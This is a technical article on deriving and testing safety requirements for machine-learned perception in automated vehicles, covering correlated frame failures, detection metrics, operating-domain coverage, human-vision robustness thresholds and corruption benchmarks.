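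The paper states that a per-frame failure probability of 0.027 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, but it then selects a required accuracy of 0.889. That allows a failure rate of 0.111, about four times the calculated limit. The team explains that it balanced the calculation against architectural mitigations and offline validation results. Allowing for mitigations can be legitimate, since a tracker that bridges short gaps makes a missed frame less dangerous, but the paper doesn't calculate how far the tracker justifies relaxing the requirement. Allowing for validation results is more troubling, because a requirement adjusted towards what a model already achieves no longer functions as a requirement.

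The recall and precision limits don't make up for this loss. When every example contains a marking, a model that only just meets both limits is wrong in about 9% of cases, more than three times the 0.027 (2.7%).

Another limit relies on the opposite assumption, that frames are independent. To keep the model from going 94 frames without any detection, the team allows at most 0.798 of all frames to have none. That number is the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, a formula that is correct only under independence. The growth model would have given 0.083. The recall and precision limits combine this limit with the earlier one, so they rest on incompatible assumptions about the same camera.

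### When frames fail together

Consecutive camera images, taken a hundredth of a second apart, are nearly identical. If the model loses a worn line in one of them, it will probably lose it in the next. A simple way to express this is to fix the probability *q* that a wrong frame is followed by another wrong frame. A stretch of 143 wrong frames then has the probability *p* × *q*¹⁴². These are the per-frame limits that different assumptions produce, all for the same budget of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰:

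| Assumption about the frames | Highest tolerable failure probability per frame |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.86 |
| Probability grows by 5% per frame, up to 1 | 0.24 |
| Probability grows by 5% per frame without a cap (York) | 0.027 |
| A wrong frame is followed by another 90% of the time | 0.0019 |
| A wrong frame is followed by another 95% of the time | 0.0000009 |
| All 143 frames fail together | 0.0000000006 |

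The York figure is cautious compared with the two rows above it but very optimistic compared with the three below. Even brief errors can reach the lower rows. At 100 frames per second, a *q* of 95% means that the average error lasts a fifth of a second. A single stretch of worn paint longer than 44 metres can create the conditions in the last row, where no achievable accuracy is sufficient.

A team should therefore measure the dependence between errors in successive frames before deriving a requirement from it. Using recorded drives, the team can count how often a wrong frame is followed by another and measure how long runs of errors last. It should do this separately for each condition, because glare and worn paint may produce very different runs.

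The same difficulty appears in aviation, where the derivation is mathematically cleaner. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) considers a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A missing or false warning counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The paper uses a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, to assign part of this probability to the sign detector. After an adjustment for the number of signs per flight, the detector may miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.

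The detector has 12 images in which to find the sign. The software confirms a sign if at least six images contain a detection, in any order, so it fails when seven or more are misses. If each image is missed independently with probability *p*, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

The target is met up to *p* = 0.124. Pai rounds this down to 0.1 and so requires a recall of 0.9, at which the failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵, comfortably inside the target. (He reports that an earlier assessment of the same system used a different distribution and a threshold of five detections, and tolerated a miss rate of 0.19.)

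Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated and that the independence assumption doesn't hold. He argues that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, which testers must then verify on real, correlated sequences. This works for the requirement at the top of his list, that the system as a whole misses a sign in fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of operations, because a test on real sequences would reveal bunched errors. It doesn't work for the recall figure. If all 12 images fail together whenever one does, a detector with a recall of 0.9 misses the sign in 10% of operations, 500 times the target. Even mild bunching can push the failure probability above the target. If one sign in a thousand is so dirty that the detector misses it in every image, recall falls by about a tenth of a percentage point, but the failure probability rises to at least five times the target.

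SMIRK avoids much of this because its team set the requirement for whole sequences (at least four detections in five images, in 99% of sequences). The model would need a recall of about 96.7% per image if misses were independent and 99% if they always filled whole sequences, but the team can count failed sequences directly without knowing which is true. The same approach would suit lane centring, although counting failures becomes impractical at rates like 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

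### Which errors the score should count

A requirement with the right window and a defensible probability can still fail because of its metric. Hawkins (2025) gives the example of a stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI. The vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins uses that number, the frame rate and the braking distance to derive three requirements. The model must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres, report no stop sign in more than 99% of frames without one, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

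Each of these three requirements corresponds to something the car might do wrong. The use case then replaces them with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Hawkins notes that the team must justify this threshold by showing that meeting it satisfies the original three requirements. It seems hard to show this, because a detector that never raises a false alarm but finds the sign in only 90% of frames has an average precision of 0.90. It would pass the combined requirement but fail the first of the original three.

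Average precision can also leave out false alarms. In the worked example with four pedestrians and five detections, the last detection is a false alarm, but it does not affect the score because no real pedestrian comes after it in the ranking. A model could add a hundred more false alarms at the bottom of the list and still score 0.69. If the engineers set the confidence threshold low enough to include them, the car would brake for them.

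Average precision also ignores how the misses are distributed. Suppose 100 stop signs are each visible in 20 frames, and a detector misses 5% of the frames. It may miss one frame of each sign, in which case the car still detects every sign, or it may miss all 20 frames of five signs, in which case the car drives past those five. Average precision can be the same in both cases, and in this example the original 95% requirement doesn't distinguish them either.

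Metrics that account for the vehicle correct some of this. *LSM*, the lane safety metric, first calculates the distance the car needs to stop, adds 10%, and requires the model to detect both lane boundaries at least that far ahead. In one of its test cases, a car travels at 100 km/h and the model detects the left boundary for only 30 metres. Precision is about 100%, because everything the model detects is correct, and recall is about 75%, but the lane safety score is 0. If the lane ended at 30 metres, a car braking at 7.5 m/s² would still be travelling at √(27.78² − 2 × 7.5 × 30) = 17.9 m/s, or 65 km/h, when it got there.

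The metric treats a sideways error as unsafe if it exceeds 80% of the free space beside the car. For the York car that limit would be 0.76 metres, close to the 0.66 metres that Shahbeigi and colleagues chose. An error counts only if it persists for at least the distance the car covers during its processing delay. Its severity depends on what is next to the lane, so drifting towards a sidewalk scores worse than drifting towards an empty verge. The final score is the lowest of the component scores, so a long detection range cannot make up for a misplaced line.

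The difference is large for real detectors as well. On one simulated rural road, LaneATT had a recall of 0.77 but an average safety score of 0.13. On a simulated motorway, UFLD had a precision of only 0.42 but a safety score of 0.93. Its lines were about 30 centimetres off, which was too far to count as matches but harmless to the car. All these tests ran in a simulator because the public lane benchmarks don't include the vehicle's speed or an exact map.

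Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, measured the outcome more directly. They connected four lane detectors to the steering controller of OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, simulated one second of driving in 100 scenes, and recorded how far the car strayed from the lane centre. The standard accuracy score, which counts lane points within 20 pixels of the truth, ranged from 0.78 to 0.93. The average maximum deviation ranged only from 0.18 to 0.21 metres, and the detector with the lowest accuracy kept the car as close to the centre as the others. With an adversarial patch on the road, that detector had the second-lowest accuracy but the smallest deviation of the four.

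The paper's main claim is weaker than this comparison. Sato and Chen report a negative correlation between accuracy and deviation and take it as a sign that better accuracy may have made driving worse. But deviation is an error, so taken at face value, a negative correlation means the car stayed closer to the centre in scenes where accuracy was higher.

A separate minimum recall for pedestrians whom the car might hit would reveal failures that an overall figure can hide, even one that gives those pedestrians more weight. For example, a model that misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians has a recall of 98%, whether all 20 are on distant sidewalks or ten of them are in the car's path and within its stopping distance. If 40 of the 1,000 are in the path and within that distance, the model in the second case finds only 75% of the people for whom the car has to brake. Counting each of the 40 ten times as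 much as anyone else lowers the overall recall only to 92%, which could still seem acceptable. To set a separate minimum, the team would have to define the path and the stopping distance. Because these depend on the speed, the tyres and the brakes, the same model could pass in one vehicle and fail in another.

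## Over which conditions must the requirement hold?

A team can define the conditions under which a requirement such as 90% recall must hold either by listing them or by requiring the model to handle any change to an image that human eyesight can handle.

### Splitting the ODD into a tree

In their lane-centring case study, Shahbeigi and colleagues list the conditions as subsets of the ODD, called PODs. They draw the ODD as a tree whose main branches are scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic. Environmental conditions branch into weather, and weather into sun and rain. They first set the model's performance limits for one POD, in sunshine. They then change an attribute, for example from sun to rain, to get the next POD, and continue until the PODs cover everything in the ODD that matters to the model.

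The team leaves out attributes that don't affect the model, since they would only add more PODs, and records the omission. For example, Shahbeigi and colleagues would keep road surface quality but suggest that ambient temperature may not matter. The record is useful because such judgements can be wrong. A companion paper with the same first author lists extreme temperature as something that can degrade camera images.

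Merging PODs can also add conditions that the team never examined. In the case study's diagram, a POD with sun and a POD with rain merge into one that contains both. If a team merged dry daylight and rain at night in the same way, the tree would show two kinds of weather and two times of day, which make four combinations, but the team would have examined only two of them.

### Turning camera faults into a grid

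The companion paper, *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, applies this kind of enumeration to the camera. It takes 22 noise factors, meaning anything that degrades the camera's output, from an earlier list and sorts them into five types. Each factor has two or three states, such as "normal", "low" and "high". A grid lists the combinations of states within a type, one per row. This is called situation coverage because it measures how many of the possible external situations the team has considered.

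| Factor type | Examples | Factors | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece-to-piece variation | Misaligned sensor, impure lens | 5 | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics, vibrating mount | 4 | 36 |
| Usage | Scratched lens, dirt, displaced camera | 6 | 108 |
| Environment | Low light, extreme temperature | 3 | 12 |
| System interaction | Windscreen distortion, unstable power | 4 | 24 |

Each row becomes a POD in a requirement. In the team's example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position under all conditions of the first POD, where the camera is not degraded. The example still lacks a minimum recall and a position tolerance. It would be unreasonable to demand the same performance in the last row of the usage grid, where the camera is out of place and the lens is heavily scratched and obstructed. The requirement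 there might be that the vehicle detects the damage and stops.

The team also records which factors depend on one another, to remove impossible combinations. This shortens only one of the five grids, the usage grid, which shrinks from 144 rows to 108. That reduction is consistent with a single rule, that a vehicle impact always displaces the camera. The table lists two more dependencies among the usage factors, and enforcing all three as strict rules would leave 70 rows. But the team links scratches to obstructions because they *often* occur together, so a scratch on an otherwise clear lens is still possible, and deleting such rows would remove real situations from the tests.

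A bigger problem is that the definitions of the states depend on how well perception works. A "low" lens scratch is one that AI perception can tolerate, and a "high" one impairs object detection. A model can therefore hardly fail in the low state or pass in the high one, and a better model would change which scratches count as low or high. The team could avoid this circularity by defining the states physically, for instance by the share of the lens that is scratched.

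The grid also excludes factors that only slow the camera or make it drop frames, because these don't alter the content of an image. But they matter for lane centring, because lost frames use up the 0.94 seconds for which the tracker may extrapolate.

The York and Warwick paper is a position paper. It describes the expert input as illustrative, assumes the consultations with sensor engineers and safety assessors, and tests no model. It leaves the problem of scale to future work on how to identify the most critical PODs.

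### What the combinations cost

If the team tests each of the five types separately, it has 72 + 36 + 108 + 12 + 24 = 252 rows. If it combines them, it has 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24, or about 80.6 million. If each row needs 1,000 labelled pedestrians for a usable recall figure, the team needs 252,000 labelled pedestrians for the separate tests and about 80.6 billion for the combined ones. These totals don't include variations in the road or the weather.

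Testing each type of condition separately is feasible because it ignores interactions between types. The model is tested with a scratched lens only in good light, and in low light only with an unscratched lens. On a road at night, a scratch can spread the glare of oncoming headlights across the image and hide a pedestrian the model would have detected with either problem alone.

The usual compromise is combinatorial testing, which *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, describes for combined disturbances. The tester builds a covering array, a short list of tests in which every pair of states of any two factors occurs together at least once. For three factors with two states each, four tests are enough instead of eight:

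| Test | Scratched lens | Low light | Displaced camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. But no test has all three problems at once, so the tester would miss a failure that occurs only then.

For the 22 camera factors, about 20 rows are enough to cover every pair. But scratches, obstructions and windscreen distortion have three states each, which makes 27 combinations, so 20 rows leave at least seven of them untested. *TestifAI* points out that the method assumes most failures involve only a few factors. That may be optimistic for a camera, because dirt, darkness and wear can each remove a little contrast and together make a pedestrian invisible.

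A claim of full pairwise coverage also means little without the list of factors. *M³-Test* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, points out that what the tests guarantee depends on how testers divide the inputs into factors. With 22 separate factors, the camera team needs about 20 rows to cover all pairs. If it instead treated each of the five types as a single factor, with 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 states, it would need at least 72 × 108 = 7,776 rows. It could report full pairwise coverage in both cases.

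*WM-Cov* (2026) uses pairwise coverage for simulated driving, on the grounds that failures often arise from interactions between the context and the behaviour of road users. It combines the coverage of single conditions and of pairs into one weighted score. This makes test sets easier to compare, but like overall recall, the score can be high even when the tests omit a dangerous pair.

### Similar images, different causes

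A test grid with a single "blur" factor would be too coarse, because a detector that copes with one kind of blur may fail with another. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss et al., 2026) classifies degradations by both their cause in the imaging process and their visible effect, which gives 12 groups. An out-of-focus lens, a moving camera and excessive smoothing by the image software all produce blur, but motion blur depends on movement during the exposure, while defocus blur depends on the object's distance.

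Becker and colleagues also find that severity levels are often not comparable. Level 3 of one degradation can distort an image far more than level 3 of another, and two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" use different scales. They therefore measure how much each level changes the image. A team setting a limit on degradation needs such a measure too, along with a reason for the limit it chooses.

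### Human eyesight as the yardstick

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) argue in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that a change to an image that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the model's either.

To find changes relevant to safety, the researchers used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 hazards in computer vision. Each entry names a place in the vision process (light source, medium, object, observer or algorithm), a property, and a way that property can go wrong. For example, defocus blur matches entry 1018, which concerns the observer's focus. The researchers removed entries about the algorithm, the number of observers and time, which left 954. They then examined 50 image transformations from two software collections. Of these, 45 matched an entry, and 31 of those could be varied continuously. They tested eight, each matching a different entry, which left 946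 entries without a test of their own. Removing the entries about time matters particularly for driving, because a single image cannot show a flickering headlight or a long run of blurred frames.

The setting of a transformation is a poor guide to its effect. Extra brightness can reveal a car in a dark photograph and wash it out in a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore define the visual change Δᵥ between an original image *x* and its changed version *x*′:

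- Δᵥ(*x*, *x*′) = 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image
- Δᵥ(*x*, *x*′) = 1 − VIF(*x*, *x*′) otherwise

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original image's visual information remains, with 1 meaning all of it. A second image-quality measure determines whether people can see the change. In one of the team's examples, brightening a photograph of a car produces a Δᵥ of 0.507, and defocusing the same photograph produces 0.985.

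The team uses this measure in two requirements. Correctness-preservation compares the model's performance *m*, such as its accuracy, on changed and original images:

*m*(changed images with Δᵥ ≤ *t*_c) ≥ *m*(original images)

Prediction-preservation uses *s*, the share of images that keep the label the model gave them before the change:

*s*(images with Δᵥ ≤ *t*_p) ≥ *s*(images with almost no change)

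The thresholds *t*_c and *t*_p mark how much change people tolerate before their accuracy or the consistency of their answers drops. Prediction-preservation needs no correct labels, so a team could check it on unlabelled footage from its own cars. But neither requirement sets a minimum performance, and Awadid and Robert's definition does not either.

### How much change people tolerate

To measure the thresholds, Hu and colleagues showed photographs to about 2,000 people recruited online. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant chose between "car" and "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. For each transformation the team used 1,000 pairs of original and changed images and had five people judge every image, 80,000 judgements in all. It then sorted the changed images by Δᵥ and looked for the point at which people did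 significantly worse. These are the results for ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs:

| Transformation | *t*_c (correctness) | *t*_p (prediction) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
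| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(For brightness, the paper's text gives slightly lower values than its table, 0.80 and 0.86.)

The thresholds depend partly on the size of the experiment. With fewer participants, a drop in human accuracy has to be larger to be statistically significant, so the measured threshold tends to rise, which could make the requirement for the model stricter.

The thresholds also depend on the images. With CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, people tolerated frost only up to 0.61 instead of 0.84. Hu and colleagues say that the thresholds can't carry over to a different kind of image. A car manufacturer would have to repeat the experiment with images from its own camera, and with pedestrians or lane markings instead of cars.

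### Why every classifier failed

The team checked 13 image classifiers. For one of them, ResNet50, accuracy on images with Gaussian noise was 0.0045 lower than on the originals, or 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To show with 95% confidence that there is no loss, the upper limit of the estimate has to be zero or less:

0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145

This is above zero, so ResNet50 fails. It fails prediction-preservation as well, at 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085.

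None of the 13 classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the check itself accounts for part of this result. With a standard deviation of 0.0061, even a classifier with no measured loss would fail, at 0.0100. ResNet50 was 99.53% accurate on the original images and would have to be one percentage point more accurate on the noisy ones to pass, which would put it above 100%. The standard deviation describes the variation between batches of 50 images, and larger batches would reduce it. The estimated losses are therefore more informative than the pass/fail results. Accuracy fell by about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for the ImageNet classifiers and by 0.8 to 8 points for those trained on CIFAR-10.

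Hu and colleagues argue that measuring prediction-preservation exposes unstable models that measuring accuracy alone would not. In their example, one of seven classifiers ranked second for accuracy after JPEG compression but last for keeping its labels. However, the figures in this comparison are inconsistent. Another classifier was right on 99.27% of the original images and kept its label on 97.73% after compression, so it must have been right on at least 97.0% of the compressed images, but the table gives 94.43%.

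### Is human vision the right bar?

Hu and colleagues showed people each image for 200 milliseconds. They kept the exposure short to make the comparison with a classifier fair, because a brief glimpse leaves the brain little time for feedback. But a driver approaching a crossing can watch it for several seconds and see people move, and would probably recognise a pedestrian through worse degradation than a glimpse allows. If the safety requirement is based on a competent and careful driver, as in the UN rules, the measured range may be too narrow.

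A larger experiment suggests that human performance is too high a bar for some image changes and too low for others. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested 7,718 people on 14 kinds of image corruption, using 16 classes of object. No model matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was widest for blur. A team that required human performance on blurred images might have to reject every available model, even if the car's radar could compensate. Under very heavy Gaussian noise (Δᵥ above 0.85), however, the three best models were more accurate than people. A requirement that stopped where human vision fails would leave out conditions that these models could partly handle.

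Retraining can also narrow the gap between models and people. When Shen and colleagues retrained a standard ResNet50 on images covering a wide range of corruption, its score for median blur rose from 0.64 to 0.83, where 1 means that a model is at least as accurate as people throughout.

People also reacted in much the same way to four types of noise, while the models' reactions varied by type. One human experiment could therefore set the threshold for all four, but the team would still have to test the model on each type separately.

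The ODD may include conditions in which people cannot see well. If a driverless taxi operates in fog too thick for a person to make out a pedestrian 50 metres away, its pedestrian requirement must hold in that fog too. If it does not, the manufacturer must exclude such fog from the ODD or make the taxi slow down in it.

### From naming objects to finding them

A pedestrian detector has to locate people as well as recognise them, which the 2022 experiment didn't test. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extend the method by splitting detection into two tasks. Participants first mark where the objects are, then name objects that someone else has marked. The precision of the whole detection is the product of the two:

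precision(detection) = precision(location) × precision(class, given the location)

A model that meets the requirement for both tasks also meets the requirement for detection, up to the smaller of the two human thresholds. The reverse may not be true, because a gain in one task can offset a loss in the other.

Scoring location and class separately can reveal differences that average precision does not show. Two detectors had the same average precision of 0.39 for people in a public set of photographs. One scored 0.77 for meeting the location requirement and 0.84 for the class requirement, and the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. Which detector is better depends on the rest of the vehicle. In SMIRK, for instance, the radar finds an object before the camera model classifies it as a pedestrian or not, so the class score might matter more.

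*DecompoVision* reports checks on 13 object detectors, but the evidence from human participants is more limited than before. According to the project's page *Human Experiment*, participants saw only two transformations, artificial frost and changed brightness.

Human thresholds could still help with the camera grid. A team could set the boundary of the "low" state for a scratch at the visual change where people begin to miss pedestrians, rather than at the limit of what the model tolerates. "Low" would then mean the same thing for every model. This would not work for a displaced camera or a distorting windscreen, because Δᵥ covers changes in pixel values and not shifts in their position. Those conditions need a physical limit, such as the largest camera angle at which the estimated lane position stays within its tolerance.

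## How is a model tested on artificially degraded sensor data?

The cheapest way to test a pedestrian detector in fog is to add the fog with software. Testers take images that people have already labelled, degrade them and run the model again. The pedestrians stay where they were, so the old labels remain correct. Testers can also give every model exactly the same fog, which is impossible on a road.

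### Running the test

The team chooses the degradations from the conditions it has already listed, such as weather and camera faults, and sets several severity levels for each. It applies each level to the whole test set, scores the model on every degraded copy, and looks for the level at which the score falls below the requirement. Here are invented recall figures for an old and a new pedestrian detector:

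| | Clean | Fog 1 | Fog 2 | Fog 3 | Blur 1 | Blur 2 | Blur 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| New detector | 96% | 94% | 91% | 82% | 92% | 80% | 56% |

If the required recall is 90%, the new detector passes up to fog level 2 and blur level 1, while the old one passes only on clean images.

Published benchmarks usually report averages instead. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages the score *P* over all *N*ₛ severity levels of each corruption and then over all *N*_c corruptions. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides the result by the clean score:

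mPC = (1/*N*_c) Σ_c (1/*N*ₛ) Σₛ *P*_c,ₛ

rPC = mPC / *P*_clean

The new detector averages 89% in fog and 76% with blur, so its mPC is 82.5% and its rPC is 82.5 / 96, or 86%. The old detector has an mPC of 60% and an rPC of 67%. (Some benchmarks use the name "mean resilience rate" for a similar ratio, which *Sensor Corruption Robustness Benchmarks* lists next to mean corruption error.)

Mean corruption error (mCE) compares the model's errors *E* with those of a baseline model, one corruption at a time, and averages the ratios:

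mCE = (1/*N*_c) Σ_c (Σₛ *E*_c,ₛ / Σₛ *E*_c,ₛ of the baseline)

With the old detector as the baseline, the ratio is (6 + 9 + 18) / (20 + 30 + 40) = 37% in fog and (8 + 20 + 44) / (30 + 50 + 70) = 48% with blur. The mCE is the average of the two ratios, about 42%, and lower is better.

These averages don't show that the new detector fails at blur level 2. The mCE also depends on the baseline. If the old detector had made half as many errors, the new detector's mCE would double. The rPC has the same weakness as Awadid and Robert's definition of robustness, because a detector that finds only 60% of pedestrians at every level gets a perfect rPC of 100%.

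Awadid and Robert add useful rules for when to stop testing. If the model's behaviour changes by no more than the permitted amount, the engineer reports a pass. If the change is slightly too large, the engineer lowers the intensity until the change is within the limit, and if it is far too large, the engineer stops. They don't put a number on "slightly", and stopping early leaves the failure level unknown. Alternatively, the engineer can continue down to zero intensity whatever the result, which seems better for a vehicle because it shows how the model's behaviour varies with intensity, though it takes more runs. They tried the process on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection in industry, but the results are confidential.

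### From ImageNet-C to driving data

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced mean corruption error in 2019, using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the baseline. They introduced it with ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs altered by 15 types of corruption at five severity levels. According to *Object Detection Quality*, ImageNet-C inspired similar versions of three detection datasets, called Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. Michaelis and colleagues made these versions and found that standard detectors kept only 30 to 60% of their performance on clean images.

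On the street scenes of Cityscapes-C, the common detector Faster R-CNN had an mPC of 12.2 points of average precision and an rPC of 33.4%, which implies a clean score of 36.5. Training it on images repainted in the style of artworks raised its mPC to 17.2 and its rPC to 47.4%. The implied clean score was almost unchanged at 36.3, so the training helped only on degraded images. The highest mPC in HyperAI's *Robust Object Detection On Cityscapes 1*, a table of published results, is 22.6.

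Engineers can now run these tests easily with MMDetection, a software toolbox for detectors. Its guide, *Corruption Benchmarking*, describes a script that tests a model on all 15 corruptions. The toolbox's developers modified the motion blur and snow effects to remove a dependency on other software, so a team comparing scores should check that they come from the same version.

Later benchmarks also cover lidar. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (2023) tested up to 11 models on degraded versions of three driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo. Degradations caused by motion reduced performance the most, although researchers had rarely studied them. Models that combine camera and lidar data were more robust overall, but those that handled degraded images better tended to handle degraded lidar data worse. Fog affects both sensors at once, so degrading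 only one simulates a sensor fault rather than fog.

Some degradations are too small for a person to notice. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* bases its lidar disturbances on the sensor's specification, and they can be as small as the removal of two points. The study tested five models, including one from Baidu's Apollo, a Level 4 driving system, and examined how detection errors affected the prediction of other road users' paths. For cameras, *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection* (2023) varied eight steps of the processing that turns raw sensor data into an image, such as noise removal and contrast adjustment. Moving away from the default settings reduced detection performance, and some models were more sensitive than others. A supplier's update to the camera software could therefore require a new robustness test even if the model is unchanged.

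*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) collected 38 categories of image degradation from the literature and used them to test two driver assistance systems at both the component and system level. Every category exposed robustness problems. Training on degraded images improved driving in unfamiliar environments.

### How much fog before the first failure?

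Testing at five severity levels shows only roughly where a model fails. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) increased the intensity of the degradation in steps of 2.5%. For each image, they recorded the lowest intensity at which the model's output differed from its output for the original image. This intensity is the first failure coefficient, and their robustness score is its average over all the images.

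They took 60 images from dashcams and 40 from COCO, a public photo collection, and simulated fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness and darkness. Faster R-CNN scored 71.9% over the seven conditions, YOLOv11s 43.5%, YOLOv5s 43.0% and Detectron2 39.6%. The overall figures conceal large differences between conditions, since YOLOv11s scored 90.5% in darkness but only 15.1% in snow. (Detectron2 is a software library that itself includes Faster R-CNN. The paper doesn't specify which of the library's models it tested, so the best and worst scores may belong to the same kind of detector.)

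Pettersen and Zhu conclude from Faster R-CNN's fog score of 0.70 that relying on the model becomes dangerous above 70% fog. But that score is an average, and it makes a poor safety limit because many images fail in lighter fog. If the failure points followed a bell curve around 70% with a standard deviation of 25 points, about the spread Detectron2 showed in fog, one image in five would fail before the fog reached 50%. Keeping failures below 1% would require fog under about 12%. Pettersen and Zhu themselves suggest that a limit may have to take the standard deviation into account.

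The score also counts any change from the clean output as a failure and no change as a success, even if the clean output was wrong. The experiment kept only the best recognised object in each image, so if that is a large car nearby, the score doesn't measure how well the model detects a pedestrian behind it.

The simulated weather also had problems. All four models' confidence dropped suddenly at about 40% and 60% rain, which suggests that the software changes the image abruptly at those settings. In snow, their confidence dropped sharply between 0 and 2.5% intensity and then recovered, so the low snow scores may partly reflect an artifact of the software. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of intensities, would need about six tests per image instead of up to 40, but it could miss an early failure like the one in snow.

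A second experiment tested detectors that a student racing team uses to find cones beside a track. Training on synthetic weather raised the overall score from 83.9% to 89.6%, and the score for sun flare from 65% to 92.5%. In snow, however, the baseline without this training scored 72.4% and the best retrained model 69.7%. Further training, including on real images of bad conditions, did not improve the overall score.

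### From image quality to stopping distance

A detector may recognise a foggy stop sign eventually and still be too late. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, therefore measured the distance at which recognition happened. Their simulated car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph while five detectors look for it. The car can stop safely if the detectors' average confidence reaches 0.75 before the remaining distance falls below the stopping distance:

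stopping distance = *s* × *r* / 3.6 + *s*² / (250 × *f*)

Here *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction of the road. The team set the limit at 25.55 metres for dry asphalt.

The first set of runs combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four levels of occlusion, from a fully visible sign to a heavily obscured one, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set added 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and additional obstacles. Many runs caused no problems, but dense fog and a low sun or darkness affected the detectors most, and adding occlusion worsened the effect.

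In one run in clear weather, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The average confidence was near zero at 25.55 metres and rose above 0.75 only at 13.55 metres. A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres in one second, so with a one-second reaction time it would have almost no distance left to brake before the sign. When the team added cloud, rain, fog and darkness to the same obstruction, confidence reached 0.75 at 11 to 12 metres, so the ambulance delayed recognition far more than the weather did. Adding fog or blur to recorded images would not have revealed this.

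The model's confidence also sometimes fluctuated. In night rain with the same obstruction, it rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 three metres later and then recovered. With a tree in front of the sign and extreme rain, it passed 0.75 at 19.55 metres but became stable only at about 8 metres. Recording only the first detection would have missed these fluctuations.

The results for rain are too favourable because Vassilev and colleagues apply the dry limit to every run to keep the runs comparable, even though they calculate a stopping distance of 50.72 metres on wet asphalt. A detector that first recognised the sign at 30 metres in heavy rain would pass, although the car couldn't stop in time.

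The detectors' average confidence is also an unusual quantity for a vehicle requirement. Any confidence below 0.20 counts as zero, so if one of the five detectors misses the sign, the other four must average 0.94 for the overall average to reach 0.75. The team uses disagreement between the detectors as a sign of poor robustness, but detectors can agree and still be wrong. When the sign's colour and texture were altered, the detectors' average confidence fell to about 0.15 at 31.55 metres while their disagreement narrowed.

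### An industrial detector and its metrics

The French company Lacroix developed a detector that finds vehicles and pedestrians in images from fixed cameras at road junctions. The same model has to work with different cameras, a problem car manufacturers share. *Robustness Testing of a Machine Learning-based Road Object Detection System* (Wozniak, Segura Rueda and colleagues, 2022) compared the detector with reference models and found that both the detector and the metrics could be improved. *Robustness Testing of an Industrial Road Object Detection System* (Wozniak, Duong and colleagues, 2023) then tested changes in the detector's hardware and software without access to the model's internals and identified where retraining on degraded images could help.

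In *Robustness Assessment of AI-Based 2D Object Detection Systems*, Wozniak, Segura and Mazo (2024) explain that average precision and average recall don't suit every system. For the junction cameras, the number of missed objects matters most, because a miss could be fatal. A drop in the score is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the images changed, so the researchers measure the visible change, as Hu and colleagues did. The distance between a clean image and its degraded copy is 1 minus a similarity index, so identical images have a distance of 0. For a lens that produces coloured edges, doubling the software setting from 0.5 to 1 raised the distance only from 0.267 to 0.303, so a detector tested at both settings would face nearly the same degradation.

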